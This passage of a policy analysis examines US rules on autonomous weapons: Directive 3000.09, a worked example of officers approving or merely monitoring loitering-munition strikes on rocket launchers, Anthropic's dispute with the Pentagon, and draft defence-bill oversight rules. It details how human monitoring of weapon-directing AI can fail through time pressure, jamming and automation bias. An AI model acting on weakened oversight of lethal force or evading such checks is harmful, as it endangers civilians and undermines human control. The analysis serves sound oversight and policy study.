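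A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, even if the doctrine anticipates something else, but its accuracy depends on what counts as critical. An officer who sends twelve munitions to search a wood has made a critical decision, and the Pentagon might not count each attack that follows as another. A second official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive provides for weapons that need no further intervention once someone has activated them.

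### The overdue directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. The public doesn't know whether the Pentagon has changed the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon or clarified what it means for an operator to select a target. The memorandum also promised a classified annex on sensitive issues, so part of the answer may stay secret.

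The memorandum requires the AI that US forces adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor how a system runs and what results it has, and to correct it when necessary. The definition doesn't mention approval before a strike or specify when the correction must come. An operator who calls off a munition ten seconds before impact takes corrective action, but so does an engineer who learns the next morning that the munition hit a bus and then retrains the software, too late to help the passengers.

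There is a reasonable case for yearly reviews. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision as a Pentagon official, said his team wrote it so that it could adapt to new technology. He isn't especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change. The directive would cover both weapons and any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without an operator. Suppose a program spots a vehicle, chooses a drone and sends it the coordinates. The drone has selected nothing, so on its own it looks semi-autonomous at most, while the program has no warhead and may not look like a weapon. A reviewer who examined only the drone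 could miss that no person had chosen the target. The proposed definition would cover the program too, but not a tool like Maven as long as people approve its recommendations.

### Eight launchers, two orders

Suppose a brigade is hunting eight rocket launchers hidden in a forestry plantation. Analysts have a file on each, and the commander has approved all eight as targets. Twelve loitering munitions will search the plantation during the morning while one officer watches their video. The commander could require the officer to approve each attack, or let the software start attacks and give the officer 30 seconds to stop each one.

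| Criterion | The officer approves each attack | The officer monitors and can stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One of the eight launchers, in the officer's judgement | A vehicle that matches one of the eight files and is within 1 km of that launcher's last confirmed position |
| Age of the data | The officer takes it into account | A sighting expires after seven minutes, and a drone must then film the launcher again |
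| Certainty | Reasonable certainty | A score that proved right at least 97 times in 100 in tests in similar woodland |
| Civilians | At most two expected casualties, and never excessive harm | No attack if the sensor detects an unlisted vehicle, or a person away from the launcher, within 150 metres |
| Area and time | The plantation, until noon | The plantation except for a 300-metre strip beside the public road, until noon |
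| Stopping | No attack without approval | On the officer's command, or automatically if the video link fails or anyone reports civilians entering |
| Number of attacks | One per approval | Two, then none until the officer has reviewed film of both |
| Record | Who approved the attack, when, and on what picture | The picture, score, age of the sighting, software version and time available to the officer, for every attack and every attack the software broke off |

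The order for approval can be short because the officer can judge cases it doesn't cover. An officer who sees a launcher parked beside a school bus needs no rule about school buses. In the order for monitoring, the commander has to anticipate the bus before launch, and will inevitably overlook something else. It would be sensible to also have the software request approval whenever a case doesn't clearly fit the criteria. The commander would then monitor the easy attacks and approve the difficult ones, as long as the software could identify the difficult ones correctly.

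The seven-minute limit is calculated by assuming that an analyst is 97 per cent sure that a target is a launcher when a drone films it, that the commander wants to be at least 90 per cent sure at the moment of attack, and that 1 per cent of the launchers still in place drive off each minute. After seven minutes the certainty is 0.97 × 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or just over 90 per cent, and after eight it is below 90. By the same method, a building's file would stay valid for about three years if 2 per cent of buildings change their use each year.

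The limit on attacks matters most when several matches arrive together. Suppose the officer needs 20 seconds to judge a picture and four munitions find matches at the same moment. If the officer has to approve each attack, judging all four takes 80 seconds, by which time a launcher may have moved. If the officer is monitoring, they can judge only one before the 30 seconds run out, and the other three attacks go ahead unexamined. The limit of two attacks would reduce the number of unexamined attacks to one or two.

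The commander also gives up some discretion over civilian harm. Under an approval rule, the officer could accept a risk to a forestry worker in order to destroy a launcher that was about to fire on a town. The monitored munitions would break off the attack if they detected the worker, because nobody has found a reliable way to automate that judgement. Some launchers that an officer could lawfully have attacked would therefore escape. The munitions could also fail to detect a worker hidden under the trees and attack anyway.

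Monitoring makes it harder to establish afterwards what the officer did. An investigator can ask an officer who approved an attack why they did so, but an officer who didn't stop one may have looked carefully and agreed with it, or may have been looking at another screen. The record therefore needs to include how long the officer had to intervene and what their screen showed. It should also cover attacks the software broke off, since these could show how often it nearly attacked the wrong target.

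The twelve munitions could count as semi-autonomous under either order, because a person selected all eight launchers. If the commander had approved only "rocket launchers in the plantation" and left the software to start attacks, the munitions would be autonomous even with an officer watching. One bill before the U.S. Congress explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons in its definition of autonomous weapons.

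### Anthropic and the final decision

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. According to PureSource News, an anonymous site and a weak source, the administration cancelled the company's federal contracts and called it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

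Anthropic did not object to all military use. Bloomberg reported that US forces used Anthropic's tools in the Iran operations, and NOTUS cites reports that the company's model Claude helped organise the 1,000 attacks on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force.

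The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders answer for the use of force, so a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Bondar and Mande similarly want the military to own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. Commanders have an obvious reason to worry about software that a company could switch off during a battle.

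Anthropic's argument about reliability is separate, since a particular model can be too error-prone for a use that is lawful in principle. The company may also know more than its customer about how its models fail. On Aurel Sari's reading, article 57 does not reserve the checking of targets for humans, so "any lawful use" can include attacks in which no person approves the individual target. The Pentagon could accept Anthropic's doubts without giving the company a veto by putting the same limit in Directive 3000.09.

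Even with a promise that humans will make the final decision, people can disagree about which decision that is. In the launcher example, the commander decides before the search to use force against eight launchers, and the officer can stop each attack. The Pentagon might reasonably call the commander's order the final human decision. Someone who thinks a person must decide on each attack would disagree, because under the monitoring order nobody has to decide that a particular launcher should be destroyed at that moment.

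### The defence bill and the new command

Congress may settle some of this by law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or end an attack. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. These rules would cover the stopping conditions and the audit record in the launcher example, but apparently not the expiry date or the limit on attacks.

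The draft also prohibits applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't describe what that judgement would look like. So a defence secretary who thought monitoring was an appropriate level could probably comply without anyone approving individual strikes. Testing may also be a weak point, because the committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

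The House version is less specific about autonomous weapons and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it does address decision-support systems. It would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including developing targets and choosing weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover tools like Maven, which can shape a target list long before anyone launches a weapon.

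The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final version after Thanksgiving, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports. If Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate provisions are largely based, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so similar provisions could well return.

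The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, to build up its drones and robotic weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 to choose the command's first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 to start initial operations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law, but some of the budget and purchasing authority Hegseth wants may need legislation.

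Under a similar plan in the Senate bill, the new command would train forces and develop doctrine, but other commands would use the weapons in combat. Central Command would presumably still write the target list and attack criteria for a war in the Middle East. But the organisation that buys a weapon and trains its crews can influence those criteria through default settings, such as the minimum score for an attack or the number of seconds an officer has to stop one. A regional staff preparing for war in a hurry may well keep the defaults.

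### Working with allies

Some allied standards would be hard to reconcile with monitoring. NATO doctrine lets an operator use an electronic sensor for positive identification. A munition's camera is a sensor, so a monitored attack might comply if the allies agreed that software could make the identification, but it would not comply if they thought a person had to interpret the picture.

The British manual requires constant review of target lists. The order for monitoring could serve this rule better than the order for approval, because an expiry date forces a review that a busy approving officer might skip. Under either order, a list that a commander signs and nobody reviews again would not meet the British standard. A writer on the Australian Army's discussion site suggested a second approver for some strikes. This is not official policy, but it would add a human decision where the new US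 doctrine anticipates removing one.

Coalitions would have to manage these differences within a single operation. In Afghanistan, the nationality of an aircraft determined which rules applied to a strike. Similarly, an American munition that attacks unless someone stops it might search the same plantation as an allied munition that waits for approval. In Kosovo, allied governments could veto individual targets, but they would not have time to veto a launcher that software had found ten seconds earlier. An ally that wanted to influence such strikes would have to get its conditions into the order before launch, perhaps by excluding a village or lowering the limit on attacks.

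### Speed, staff and jamming

When Hegseth announced the new command, he said the pace of war was "changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Bondar and Mande say that hitting a target with one small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, so an army that wants drones in very large numbers will run out of people. At five people per drone, 1,000 drones in the air would need 5,000 people, but 84 officers could monitor them all if each could monitor twelve.

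They also argue that waiting is risky, because Russia learns from every attack by its autonomous drones. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything alone and that Russia has come closest, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The risk of falling behind is real either way, but less urgent if the Russian drones still need a lot of help.

Letting one person supervise more drones is a better argument for monitoring than striking faster. If a munition takes five minutes to reach its target, an officer can usually consider the strike during the flight, so approval may cause no delay. Seconds matter more in defence against incoming missiles, or when a launcher fires and drives off within two minutes.

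Monitoring also doesn't solve the problem of jamming, because an officer who can't receive video or send a command can't approve or stop an attack. The munition must then either break off or finish the attack unsupervised. If it always breaks off, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, so commanders will be tempted to remove the requirement to break off from the order. Monitoring would then disappear in the battles where the enemy jams most.

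One objection to the change is political. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war, which is plausible but hard to test. There is more evidence for the practical objection that the Pentagon may not be ready to monitor its AI properly. In October the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

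Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Continuous monitoring here means tracking how well the software works over time, not watching individual strikes. The officer watching the plantation still relies on that tracking, because a score that was right 97 times in 100 in summer tests might be right only 80 times in 100 in snow, and nobody would learn this from one munition's video.

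Automation bias could also be more dangerous with monitoring, because a monitor who trusts the system too much can let it proceed by doing nothing. The army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on Maven's suggestions still had to act on each one.

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped more AI would help fix targeting problems, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for people to review. Software used this way could not start an attack, and a false alarm would usually only delay one.
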